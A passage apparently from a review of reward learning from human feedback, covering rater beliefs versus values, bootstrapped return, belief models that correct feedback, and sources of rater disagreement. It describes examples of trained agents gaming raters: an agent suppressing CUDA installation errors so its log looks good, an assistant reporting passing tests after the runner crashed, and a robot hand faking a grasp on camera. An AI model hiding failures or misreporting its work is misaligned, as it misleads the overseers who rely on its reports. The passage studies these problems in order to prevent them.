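- Partial return is the total reward within the clip. Here it is −1 for both clips, and it ignores whatever comes next. Standard RLHF assumes that raters judge this way.
- Bootstrapped return is the partial return plus the value of the position where the clip stops. A value function gives the total reward that the rater expects from each position onwards, so in this example it is minus the number of steps the rater thinks remain.
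- Cumulative advantage compares each move with the best move available. A move's advantage is 0 if it is the best one and negative otherwise. Regret is the same total with the sign reversed, so lower is better.

| | Solid ends: left | Solid ends: right | Wraps around: left | Wraps around: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Value of the final cell | −5 | −3 | −1 | −3 |
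| Bootstrapped return | −6 | −4 | −2 | −4 |
| Regret | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If raters judge by partial return, both should choose at random. If they judge by either of the other scores, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the rater who believes the ends are solid will pick the step to the right 88% of the time, and the other rater will pick the step to the left just as often. Dandekar and colleagues' model also accounts for what happens next, but it uses what the rater expects this particular agent to do.

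Knox and colleagues, who proposed the regret model, proved that if raters judge by regret, unlimited labels are enough to recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. There is no such guarantee if raters judge by partial return. For instance, if each step outside the treasure cell earned 1 point instead of costing 1, the robot should avoid the treasure forever. But if two clips of the same length never reach the treasure and have equal partial returns under the original reward, they also have equal partial returns under the new one, so raters' choices between them wouldn't reveal the change.

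They also tested the two models on 1,812 choices by 50 people who compared clips of a delivery van. The regret model predicted the choices better, with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. The improvement is modest. Roughly speaking, the regret model assigned a 57% chance to the choices people made, and partial return assigned 54%.

This is good evidence that people look beyond the end of a clip, but we can learn little from it about false beliefs. The researchers taught participants the rewards and how the van moves, and excluded people who scored poorly on a test of understanding. The regret model also assumes that raters can recognise the best behaviour.

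That assumption leads to an error in the corridor. A learning program that uses the regret model works out the best moves from its own map, which shows solid ends. If a rater repeatedly approves of steps to the left, the program can explain those labels only by giving the left end a reward of its own, so the rater's false belief about the corridor distorts the program's estimate of what the rater wants.

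### Two simulated people with one goal

Marklund and Van Roy avoid this by estimating the reward and the value function separately, without assuming that the rater's value function is accurate. This is possible because the labels depend on rewards throughout the clip but on the value function only at the clip's end.

Suppose the robot starts in cell 2 and takes two steps. In one clip it goes left and comes back, and in the other it goes right and comes back. Both clips end in cell 2, so the rater's expectations about what happens next are the same for both and cancel out. The rater who believes in wrapping around will therefore be indifferent, despite preferring cell 1 as a place to stop. A rater who liked cell 1 for its own sake, by 3 points say, would pick the first clip about 95% of the time.

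The general result assumes two axioms. The first is that the rater's preferences between whole futures follow some reward function, so the rater prefers futures with more reward in the long run. The second is that the rater prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following from it. The rater's beliefs about how the world works and how the agent will behave may be wrong, but they must be the same for every clip. They must also imply that the agent's starting position doesn't affect how often it visits each position in the long run.

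Marklund and Van Roy prove from these axioms that bootstrapped return, with some reward function and some value function, describes all the rater's preferences between clips. They also prove that any reward function that works in such a description ranks whole futures as the rater would. They call the combined result the Alignment Theorem. The proof uses the fact that the rater's mental picture can shift the reward function only by the same constant everywhere, which doesn't change the ranking of endless futures.

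A test of the idea used a 5-by-5 grid and two simulated people. Both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner and stay there. One believed the walls were solid, while the other believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. To the second person, every corner seemed close to the goal, so that person placed a high value on all of them. Each simulated person chose between pairs of short random clips, and the learning program estimated a reward and a value for every square.

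The program recovered the same goal from both sets of choices. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, with rewards ranging from 0 to 1. The researchers had made this test harder by leaving out clips that ended in the same square. Learning was much slower when they gave expectations about the future more weight by multiplying the value function by up to eight. Learning was faster when all the clips ended in the same square, especially when the value function was large.

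This clearly shows that labels can separate a goal from a false belief, but the conditions were very favourable. The simulated people followed exactly the formula that the program assumed, and 15,000 comparisons is a lot for a world with 25 squares.

The method also works if raters ignore the future and judge by partial return, because the program can then set the value function to zero. It can fail if raters judge each move by what they expected it to do. For example, if the robot in cell 1 pushes left and bumps into the wall, a rater who still believes that moving left from there wraps around may approve because they expected the move to work. Marklund and Van Roy show that none of the three learning methods reliably recovers the rater's goal from such labels. The delivery experiment doesn't show whether real people with false beliefs judge this way.

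### When a means looks like an end

Much reward learning still assumes that raters judge by partial return. If raters look ahead, the learned reward will include some of the value they place on getting closer to a goal. This gives the agent credit for progress, which *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows can be disastrous.

In their example, an agent waits in an ordinary state, passes through an unpleasant preparatory step with a reward of -1, reaches a goal with a large reward, and then starts waiting again. If the goal is worth 100 and the wait lasts 100 steps on average, repeating this cycle earns about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the learned reward gives the preparatory step 5 points, because raters were pleased to see the agent get that far. Staying there forever earns 5 learned points per step, while the full cycle earns only about 1.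 The agent therefore stays and loses 1 real point per step, which is the worst possible result.

The danger is greatest when an agent can rarely reach the goal but can stay at an intermediate step indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues point to an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the agent had to climb a ladder to get a key. The learned reward function gave it reward for being near the top, and it never left the top rung.

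The damage depends on how raters judge. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) considers raters who judge by regret while the learning program assumes they judge by partial return. With perfect learning, the best move in every position scores 0 and every other move scores less, so the agent gains nothing by delaying and its best policies stay the same. With limited data, errors can push the total score for a loop of moves above 0, and the agent may then repeat that loop forever instead of finishing the task.

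### What carries over to language models

Language-model training usually avoids these loops. Developers have generally treated each response as a complete task and trained the model to maximise the score for that response alone. Knox and colleagues argue that the reward model's score therefore acts as an advantage, a measure of how good a reply is compared with the best one available. But if raters misjudge what will follow a reply, the trained model will act on their mistake. A rater who expects a coding agent to make errors later will favour a reply that begins with a backup, and that preference becomes part of the score whether or not the agent would have made those errors.

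Separating the reward from the value function is also harder with language. When raters compare single responses to the same prompt, each response leads to its own end state, so the labels show only the sum of its reward and the value of what follows. No number of such comparisons can separate the two. In the corridor, the robot could return to cell 2 by two different paths, so the value of what followed was the same for both and cancelled out. Two different conversations never end in the same state, because the model can still refer back to everything in them.

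A coding agent is more like the corridor example. Two agents might work in different ways and leave identical files. If the next session starts from the files alone, what happens next should be the same in both cases. A rater who knows this and still prefers one way of working is probably judging how the agent worked. A reward model could also separate rewards from values under the assumption that similar texts have similar values, but the result would depend on whether that assumption was true.

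Ana's mistake is different because her 90% is a belief about the answer on the screen, while bootstrapped return deals with beliefs about what comes later. One could treat the truth as something the user discovers later. Stopping after the assertion would then be worth p − (1 − p)c, which still combines her belief (p) with how much she minds mistakes (c). To learn c from her choices, the developer would have to let some conversations run until the mistake came to light, and by then Ana would know about it too.

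Bootstrapped return also doesn't help when a rater is wrong about what has already happened. If an assistant says all the tests passed when the test runner had crashed, a rater who believes it rewards it for tested code, and the reward model learns to reward a false report. Comparing clips with the same ending wouldn't remove this error, because the rater is wrong about what happened before the end. Marklund and Van Roy leave the problem open and suggest combining their method with research on raters who see only part of what an agent does.

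## Can a model of the rater's beliefs correct the feedback?

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by asking people to judge videos of its attempts. Sometimes the hand only moved between the camera and the ball. On video this looked like a grasp, so the evaluators gave it positive feedback.

Standard training treats that feedback as a judgement of what really happened, and therefore as evidence that people like a hand in front of a ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes treating it as a judgement of what the evaluators believed had happened. If the developer knows that they thought they saw a grasp, the same feedback is evidence that they like grasping. The developer can then reward real grasps, which are easy to identify in a simulation because the program tracks the positions of the hand and the ball.

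A developer can't separate what a rater values from what the rater believes using choices alone, so the developer needs another source of information about the beliefs. The evidence that this works comes from mathematics and small simulations, mostly with artificial people. None of the studies below tested it on people's ratings of a chatbot.

### When raters see only part of what happened

The simplest false beliefs to model are those that come from missing information. A person who rates a chatbot's answer after a web search, for example, usually hasn't seen the pages the chatbot read. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, assume that a rater sees some record of events, such as a log, and considers what might have produced it. The log's apparent value is then an average over the possible explanations:

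apparent value = sum over explanations of (how likely the rater thinks the explanation is × how good the rater would find it).

The Bradley-Terry formula turns differences in apparent value into choice probabilities. With enough labels, standard training recovers the apparent values, and the policy learns to produce logs that look good.

In one of their examples, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general calculations on graphics cards. The rater reads only the log. Installing the driver is worth 1 point, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that the log doesn't show a failure. The rater would dislike this if they knew about it, so suppose that a hidden failure subtracts 6.

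When the log shows the driver but not CUDA, the agent may have stopped there, for a total of 1, or hidden a failure, for a total of −5. A rater who thinks these are equally likely values the log at −2. A visible failure has a total of −4. Hiding the failure therefore makes the result look 2 points better to this rater, although it is 1 point worse.

The table gives the average value of each plan in two cases. In the first, CUDA installs successfully 50% of the time, and a rater who sees a silent log thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure. In the second, CUDA installs successfully 10% of the time, and a more suspicious rater puts the chance of a hidden failure at 90%.

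| Agent's plan | Case 1: real value | Case 1: apparent value | Case 2: real value | Case 2: apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the agent should try to install CUDA and log any errors, but hiding them looks better to the rater, so training teaches the agent to hide them. A rater who thought a hidden failure was more than 83% likely would have prevented this. In the second case, the agent should stop after installing the driver, but to a suspicious rater a silent log looks worse than a visible failure, so training teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail.

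Lang and colleagues call the first problem deceptive inflation. The trained policy looks better to raters than the best policy does, and they overestimate it by more. The second problem is overjustification, in which raters underestimate the trained policy less than they underestimate the best policy, but the trained policy is actually worse. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

They also prove that if each situation always produces the same record, and the best-looking policies differ from the truly best ones, training leads to at least one of these problems. Moving from a truly best policy to a best-looking one raises the apparent value and lowers the real value, so the gap grows. That gap equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so the overestimate must rise, the underestimate must fall, or both. Training directly on preference labels, without a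 separate reward model, has the same problem.

### What a known belief function adds

Suppose the developer knows the rater's belief function, which gives the probability the rater assigns to each explanation of each log. The developer can then look for values that would have produced the rater's choices, given those beliefs.

Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated rater in four settings. Two were the CUDA cases above, and two involved installing the programming language Python and then the package NumPy. Standard training found the best policy in none of the four settings, while training that used the belief function found it in three.

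Modeling the rater's beliefs failed in the first CUDA case, where the agent still learned to hide its errors. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent has suppressed error messages, so the rater's choices reveal only an average of the values they place on success with normal logging and success with errors suppressed. If the rater thinks the two are equally likely, their choices fit a value of 10 for each, but they also fit 0 for success with normal logging and 20 for success with errors suppressed. An agent trained on the second pair of values would always suppress errors, and collecting more labels wouldn't help. The second CUDA case has the same ambiguity, and the researchers attribute their success there to luck.

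The NumPy task also has an ambiguous log. The default command reports only errors, so a successful installation looks the same as stopping after Python. But here the developer can work out the value of stopping from other logs that have only one explanation. The developer can then use the ambiguous log to infer the value of a success that the log doesn't show, as long as the rater thinks such a success is possible.

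This is a useful proof of concept, but the simulated rater had exactly the beliefs that the program assumed, and the program learned from exact choice probabilities in a world with seven states. No real rater assigns a probability to every sequence of events that could have produced a long log. Lang and colleagues suggest that it would be more practical to model what raters expect about the features they care about.

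### Working with features

Leon Lang and Patrick Forré took up that suggestion in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. Their formulas are the ones used earlier for the report with invented citations. In symbols, for an output x,

value(x) = λ(x) · R and rating(x) = ε(x) · R.

Here R lists how much the rater likes each feature, λ(x) lists how strongly each feature is really present, and ε(x) lists how strongly the rater believes it is present. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The developer knows λ and ε, collects ratings, and solves for R.

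Sometimes more than one R fits the ratings. Suppose two candidates differ by a list D. If ε(x) · D = 0 for every output x that the rater judged, both candidates predict the same ratings, so we can't use the ratings to tell which is right. This ambiguity matters only if λ(y) · D is not zero for some output y that the model could produce, because the two candidates then imply different true values for y.

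The paper writes the remaining ambiguity as Λ(ker E ∩ V), where ker E is the set of changes to R that leave every rating the same, V is the set of likings that the developer considers possible in advance, and Λ converts a change in likings into a change in the real values of outputs. The ambiguity vanishes when every change in V that leaves all the ratings the same also leaves all the real values the same. This holds if what raters believe they see varies enough that the real features of every possible output can be written as a weighted sum of the features raters believed were present in the outputs they judged.

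### A security flaw that nobody notices

The paper applies this to code with four features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The table shows what a rater believes about five pieces of code. The ratings are invented, based on a rater who values the four features at −5, −2, 1 and 3 respectively.

| Code | Vulnerability | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity | Rating |
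|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0 (really 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

Suppose first that the developer has only A to D. The rating of D shows that validity is worth 3. The ratings of A and B then show that a syntax error is worth −2 and simplicity is worth 1. But the rater didn't notice a vulnerability in any of the four, so the value of a vulnerability is multiplied by zero every time. That value could be −5, 0 or +5, and +5 would reward the model for writing insecure code.

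Standard training would relate D's rating to D's real features, which include a vulnerability. Since valid code is worth 3 and D received 3, the rater would appear not to mind vulnerabilities. This is worse than leaving the question open. A developer with the belief model would at least know that these ratings contain no information about how the rater values vulnerabilities.

Suppose the data also include E, in which the rater notices the vulnerability. From E's rating of −2, the developer can infer that the rater values a vulnerability at −5. The rater has still misread D, but the developer can now correct D's value from 3 to −2 without asking for a new rating. In standard training, D and E would have the same features but ratings of 3 and −2, so the best fit would value a vulnerability at −2.5, half as bad as the rater thinks it is.

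Raters therefore don't have to catch every vulnerability, or even be right when they think they have found one. If the rater had wrongly suspected a vulnerability in E, the low rating would have been just as informative, provided the developer knew about the suspicion. The method can't help if no rater ever thinks of the problem, such as a new kind of attack that none of them has heard of.

The calculation also works with preference labels, although these give only differences between ratings. If all the code in the comparisons were equally valid, raters' choices couldn't show how much they value validity. Here the choices can show this because C's validity score differs from the others.

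Knowing something about the rater's values in advance can make up for missing observations. Lang and Forré show this with a toy version of the robot hand, which has to press a button on a two-by-two grid. The rater watches from below and can't see how high the hand is, so some positions look the same as their mirror images. The developer therefore can't tell from the ratings whether pressing in one of these positions is better than pressing in its mirror image. Assuming that the rater doesn't care which way up the scene is removes the ambiguity, because the two must then have the same value, but the result depends on that assumption being right.

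### What if the developer doesn't know the rater's features?

Nobody has a complete list of the features a real rater cares about, so Lang and Forré ask when a developer could use a different list. They say one belief model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of real values and ratings that the other allows. If the covering model also leaves no ambiguity, any likings that fit the ratings give the right values, even if the developer never finds out how the rater thinks.

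For example, a rater might think only about vulnerabilities in general, while the developer's model distinguishes injection attacks from memory errors. The developer's model can reproduce the rater's judgements by giving both kinds of flaw the same value, as long as it also reproduces which flaws the rater notices. But a more detailed model can leave more ambiguity. To resolve this, raters have to notice at least one flaw of each kind, unless the developer assumes that both kinds matter equally.

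The paper proposes getting these detailed features from a foundation model, meaning a large model trained on broad data, such as a language model. As it processes a text, such a model produces large sets of internal numbers called activations. Researchers have found that many human concepts correspond to simple weighted sums of activations, which is the kind of translation that covering needs. The proposal uses two versions of the model. One should understand the output as well as possible, and the other should understand it only as well as the rater does. The developer would then:

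1. Give the rater-like version what the rater saw and record its activations.
2. Find weights that predict the rater's feedback from those activations.
3. Give the more capable version the full record of what happened, and apply the same weights to its activations.
4. Train the policy on the resulting scores.

The capable version has to recognise features the rater can't check, such as whether a difficult mathematical conjecture is true. Lang and Forré assume a model that is capable enough, because they are concerned with overseeing powerful future systems. But a more capable model doesn't solve the other half of the problem, which is reproducing the rater's mistakes.

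The paper calls this the most speculative part of its proposal and suggests three approaches. One is to tell the model, or train it further, to think like a typical human evaluator. This might change what the model writes without changing what its activations represent. In some earlier studies, researchers could tell from a model's activations that a statement was false even when the model presented it as true. If the vulnerability in D still appeared in the activations of the rater-like version, the weights could link it to D's good rating, which is the mistake that standard training makes.

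Another approach is to use an earlier version of the model, saved before training finished. It would be less capable, but it might miss different things than a person would. A weak model could overlook a problem any programmer would see and still spot an obscure one most would miss.

The remaining approach applies only when the rater's problem is missing information. The developer can show the reward model only what the rater saw while training it on the ratings, then give the same model the information the rater lacked when using it to score outputs. This is ordinary RLHF except for what the reward model reads during training, so it is probably the easiest of the three to try.

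In the earlier example, a coding assistant reported passing tests after the test runner had crashed. If raters see only the report but the reward model is also trained on the log, the reward model can learn that a crash followed by a confident report is good. If the reward model is trained on the report alone, it can learn that people like code that passes its tests. The developer can later give it the full log when it scores the policy's work, hoping it will recognise the crash and lower the score. For this to work, some of the rated reports must have mentioned failed tests, or the reward model may not learn how much people dislike test failures. It must also apply what it learned from reports to logs, which may look very different.

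Lang and Forré ran no experiments. They recommend starting with simulated raters whose features and beliefs the researchers know, so that they can calculate the ambiguity and check the predictions. They also suggest examining whether the rater-like version's activations lack the features that people miss. Until a test like that succeeds with real raters, the evidence for correcting feedback this way is the mathematics and the four simulated installation settings.

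### Can a wrong rater model do more harm than none?

If the rater noticed the vulnerability in D but didn't mind it, because the code was a script that would run once on a private computer, then the rating of 3 is correct. A developer who assumes that the rater missed the vulnerability will change the rating to −2 to correct for a mistaken belief, which overrides the rater's values, whereas standard training would have kept the rating of 3.

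Correcting a rating that was right causes a 5-point error, and so does leaving a wrong one uncorrected. If the developer has to treat all such ratings the same way, correcting them reduces the average error only if more than half of the raters missed the vulnerability. The developer could estimate that share by pointing out the vulnerability to a small sample of raters and counting how many change their rating.

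Even without a belief model, standard training assumes that raters see everything relevant and make only random mistakes, and this assumption can do serious harm when it is wrong. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases and had a program infer their goals from their behaviour. Some of these people had false beliefs. Optimists, for example, overestimated their chances of a good outcome. When the program modelled a biased person as making only random mistakes, its conclusions could be worse than its initial guess, made before it had any data on the person's behaviour.

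In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward without looking far enough ahead to see another one further away. The program infers from this that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one, or more. The person's behaviour isn't evidence for that, because they didn't consider the distant reward.

In many cases, the program drew better conclusions when it assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength than when it assumed that mistakes were random. This is encouraging for RLHF, where a developer might know that raters tend to miss vulnerabilities but not exactly how often.

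With a correct model, a biased person can even reveal more about their goals than a rational one. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers who cared about speed to different degrees. Drivers who planned far ahead all merged between two other cars, however much they liked speed. Short-sighted drivers also merged, except those who cared a lot about speed, who went off the road to overtake. The program assigned the true preference a probability of roughly 50% after observing the most short-sighted drivers, compared with about 25% after observing the drivers who planned ahead, which is no better than guessing among the four possible preferences.

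The same thing can happen with raters. As Ana's example showed, a rater who is unsure whether an answer is right can reveal more about how much they mind mistakes than one who knows, but only to a developer who knows how unsure they are. Chan and colleagues point out that gaining from a bias requires a precise model of it. Their program had one because they had created the biases themselves.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurate a model of a person has to be to infer that person's goal. They first show that when a person can choose from a continuous range of actions, an arbitrarily small error in the model can lead to a very large error in the inferred goal. But the proof relies on an artificial example in which the person departs from the model at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely to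 happen by accident.

Their second result is more reassuring:

average squared error in the inferred goal ≤ (2 / c) × D.

D measures how far the person's real choice probabilities are from the model's, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant c measures how sharply the person's choices distinguish between possible goals. If c is 1 and D is 0.02, the typical error is at most 0.2. Reducing D to 0.005 lowers that limit to 0.1.

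This guarantee depends on a condition about how choices respond to values. Roughly, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better should never lead them to choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem in which this condition fails. They also assume that the data would identify the goal if the model were correct, which excludes the kind of ambiguity in the CUDA example.

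They tested the idea with simulated biases and with 10 people who played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended not to allow enough for gravity and crashed before reaching landing pads off to one side. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then mixed it with a nearly perfect player to create models of the players that varied in accuracy. The closer a model was to the imitation of real players, the more accurately the researchers could use it to infer where the players were trying to land.

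These results make it less likely that a slightly wrong rater model will be disastrous, but they come from people's actions in a game, not from ratings. All of the models also lay between a perfect player and the real players, so each step towards the real players was an improvement. The experiment didn't test a model that was wrong in a different direction, such as a developer's assumption that a rater missed a vulnerability the rater had in fact seen. A small error in the inferred values can also matter more once a policy starts to exploit it. Hong and colleagues give no limit on how badly a policy might perform, because some environments greatly magnify small errors.

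For comparisons, Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, again provided that no ambiguity remains. If ambiguity remains, even a perfect belief model can be dangerous. They construct a case in which some values that fit all the rater's choices lead to a worse policy than standard training. A developer should therefore identify the remaining ambiguity before training on corrected values, and collect more varied examples or act cautiously where it is large.

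A belief model is easiest to justify when it relies on a record of what the rater saw. The developer can be certain that a log was not on the screen, but usually has to guess whether a rater who saw the code understood it. The theory also assumes a single rater with one set of values and beliefs. If one person notices the vulnerability in D and another misses it, the developer needs a different belief model for each of them, and so needs a statistical way to tell such raters apart.

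## When raters disagree, do they differ in values or in beliefs?

Two raters review the same code, which works but contains a security vulnerability. One rates it highly and the other marks it down. Their ratings don't show why they differ. There are at least five possible explanations, and each calls for a different response from the developer.

| Why one rater gave the higher rating | What the developer should do |
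|---|---|
| Error: they misread the rating scale | Ask for a second look, or collect more labels |
| Values: they saw the vulnerability and didn't mind it in a script that will run once | Keep both ratings and decide whose preference the model should follow |
| Belief: they think other software already blocks this kind of attack | Find out whether it does, and tell both raters |
| Reading: they thought the question was only whether the code runs | Rewrite the instructions |
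| No settled view: they had no opinion but had to enter a number | Offer a "no preference" option, or give the rating less weight |

Averaging the ratings when raters differ in values overrules the minority, but treating a false belief as a value could leave some users with insecure code. If the raters do differ in values, whose preference should count depends on which of Coyne's three roles they are playing.

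Researchers have often grouped the causes of disagreement in other ways. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) cites an earlier list of three: unclear labels, ambiguous text and differences between workers. The last includes differences in both what workers want and what they think is true.

### What raters disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence on chatbot ratings. It uses the individual ratings behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which each contain at least 10,000 pairs of responses, with each pair judged by three to five people. Leaving out cases where nobody had more than a slight preference, raters disagreed about which response was better on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

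The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted them by likely cause. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Likely source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt that allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
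| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusing for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than raters' errors. This is good evidence against treating disagreement as random noise, but weaker evidence that the raters differed in values, because the researchers inferred the causes from the responses and did not ask the raters. In one disputed pair, the two answers to a question about whether to give a gold or silver necklace were 356 and 53 words long. A rater might choose the longer answer because they enjoy detail, or because they assume it is better informed. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer without helping them spot errors,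 so some of the disagreement about length may come from differences in belief.

The category for errors also combines both kinds of disagreement. Zhang and colleagues explain that raters may miss an error or may disagree about how much it matters. The first is a difference in belief and the second is a difference in values.

Refusals for lack of ability are the category closest to beliefs about what the model can do. In one example, a user typed a garbled arithmetic problem, "Three x 9 minus s3v3n". One response called it impossible to evaluate, and the other tried to interpret it. Such refusals contributed to about 4% of disagreements, or between 1% and 2% of all pairs.

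Ordinary reward models' scores give little sign that people disagree. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict HelpSteer2's scores, which run from 1 to 5. Its scores for the two responses in a pair differed by 1.57 points on average when raters shared a preference, and by 1.34 when some raters strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. An AI judge picked a winner in about 73% of the MultiPref pairs where raters agreed and 74% of those where they disagreed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) also reports that models' ratings matched human ratings less well where people disagreed more.

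### If every question has one right answer

In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for combining observers' judgements when nobody knows the correct answers. It assumes that each item has one true label, that each rater has their own error rates, and that raters make their errors independently. A simple version works like this:

1. Take the majority's choice as a first guess at each true label.
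2. Estimate each rater's accuracy by comparing their choices with those guesses.
3. Guess the labels again, giving accurate raters more weight.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the answers stop changing.

When there are two equally likely options, a rater who is right with probability p gets a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)). A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one 90% rater outweighs five 60% raters.

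This method works well when mistakes are accidental, but it misjudges raters who share values and differ about a fact. Suppose ten equally careful raters who all value honesty judge 100 pairs. In 20 of the pairs, the better response depends on whether the model could open an attachment. It could not, but seven of the raters think it could. The method takes the majority's choices on those 20 pairs as correct. Suppose also that raters match the method's estimated answers 90% of the time, except that the three informed raters match them only 10% of the time on these 20 pairs. The method then estimates the informed raters' accuracy at 74% and everyone else's at 90%. The informed raters' weight falls from 2.2 to about 1.05, so they lose influence on all 100 pairs, including the 80 that don't involve attachments.

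Versions for preference labels can have the same flaw. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes one in which a rater either follows an ideal preference or chooses at random, and another in which each rater falls somewhere between the two. Neither allows for a careful rater who is consistently wrong about one fact. Developers can also check raters with questions whose answers they already know. These would reveal the misconception about attachments only if the developer knew the truth and thought to ask about it.

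### If something about the rater is hidden

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) do not assume that there is one right answer. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which criterion they applied.

In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college, using feedback from its mostly well-off customers. The chatbot could mention the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of customers find this information slightly annoying (−1) and 20% find it extremely useful (+20). An answer that mentions the grant has an average value of 3.2, but it loses four out of five comparisons to an answer that every customer values at 0. A reward model trained on those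 comparisons will therefore score the grant answer lower.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, a standard reward model ranks responses by their average chance of beating the alternatives, known in voting theory as the Borda count. They also prove that no method can always identify the response with the highest average value from such comparisons, because the comparisons record which response each person prefers but not by how much.

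Their proposal is to predict a range of scores for each response. In one version, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and

P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, another S-shaped curve. A large σ means that hidden context has a large effect on how people judge the response. Collecting more labels does not make σ shrink to zero, because it measures differences between judgements and not a shortage of data.

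The researchers tested this on Anthropic's preference data, in which raters had judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. When they trained on only one kind, the text of the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness. When they mixed the two without recording which was which, the figure fell to 53%, which indicated that information was missing.

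The method could not have shown whether the missing information was a value or a belief. In the earlier attachment example, half the raters think the model's admission is honest and score it 2 points above a generic summary, while the other half think it is an excuse and score it 2 points below. The admission's scores therefore have the same mean as the summary's and a standard deviation of 2. The method would learn the same thing if every rater knew the facts and half of them simply disliked being asked to paste in the text.

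Using the range to choose responses can then make matters worse. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest ranking responses by a very low point in their range, so that the policy avoids responses that some people strongly dislike. This worked well on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, where an ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher for 25% of prompts and one cautious version did so for 13%. But ranking the attachment responses by the first percentile of a bell curve would put the admission about 4.7 points below a generic summary to which every rater gave the same value. If the model really couldn't open the file, raters who knew this would all have put the admission 2 points above the summary.

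The method is more useful for finding responses that people should look at, a use Siththaranjan and colleagues also recommend. Zhang and colleagues improved its training by using ties and the strength of raters' preferences. Given one strongly disputed MultiPref pair and one other pair, their version identified the disputed one about 62% of the time, compared with 46% for an ordinary reward model and 50% for guessing. A developer would still have to check many undisputed pairs.

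### If each rater has stable tastes

A personalised reward model scores responses separately for each person. One common design describes a person as a mixture of a few typical raters, so the developer needs only a small number of a new person's choices to estimate their mixture. Personalisation suits differences in taste, such as whether people like short answers, and it avoids forcing one group's taste on another.

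It assumes that a person's past choices show what they will want in future, which is a poor assumption when those choices depended on a false belief. From the attachment example, the model would learn that one rater likes to hear that a file won't open and the other doesn't. It might then tell the first rater that a file won't open when it would, and invent a summary for the second when it wouldn't, so neither would reliably get the honest answer they both want. Similarly, someone who thinks that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis would keep getting answers that agree, and their old choices would still count against accurate answers even if they later learned the truth.

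Collecting richer comparisons does not show whether raters differ in values or in beliefs. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) argues that dealing with unrecorded differences between raters requires comparisons of three responses rather than two. Three-way comparisons could help a developer sort raters into groups, but a group that shares a misconception would look the same in the data as one that shares a taste.

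### Do consistent raters have real preferences?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should ask whether a rating expresses a preference at all before deciding how to combine it with others. They distinguish four kinds of response:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no opinion. Developers should exclude it or give it less weight.
- A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out. It contains some information, but may change with the wording or the occasion.
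- A measurement artifact comes from the rating task itself, for example because the rater was confused. Developers should fix the task or screen the raters.
- A genuine preference is a real attitude, though it may not be fully settled. Developers can train on it.

The paper proposes four tests to tell these apart. A developer can ask the same question again later, reword it, change the order of the responses, or compare a rater's answers to different questions about the same value. The paper applies the first two to existing data.

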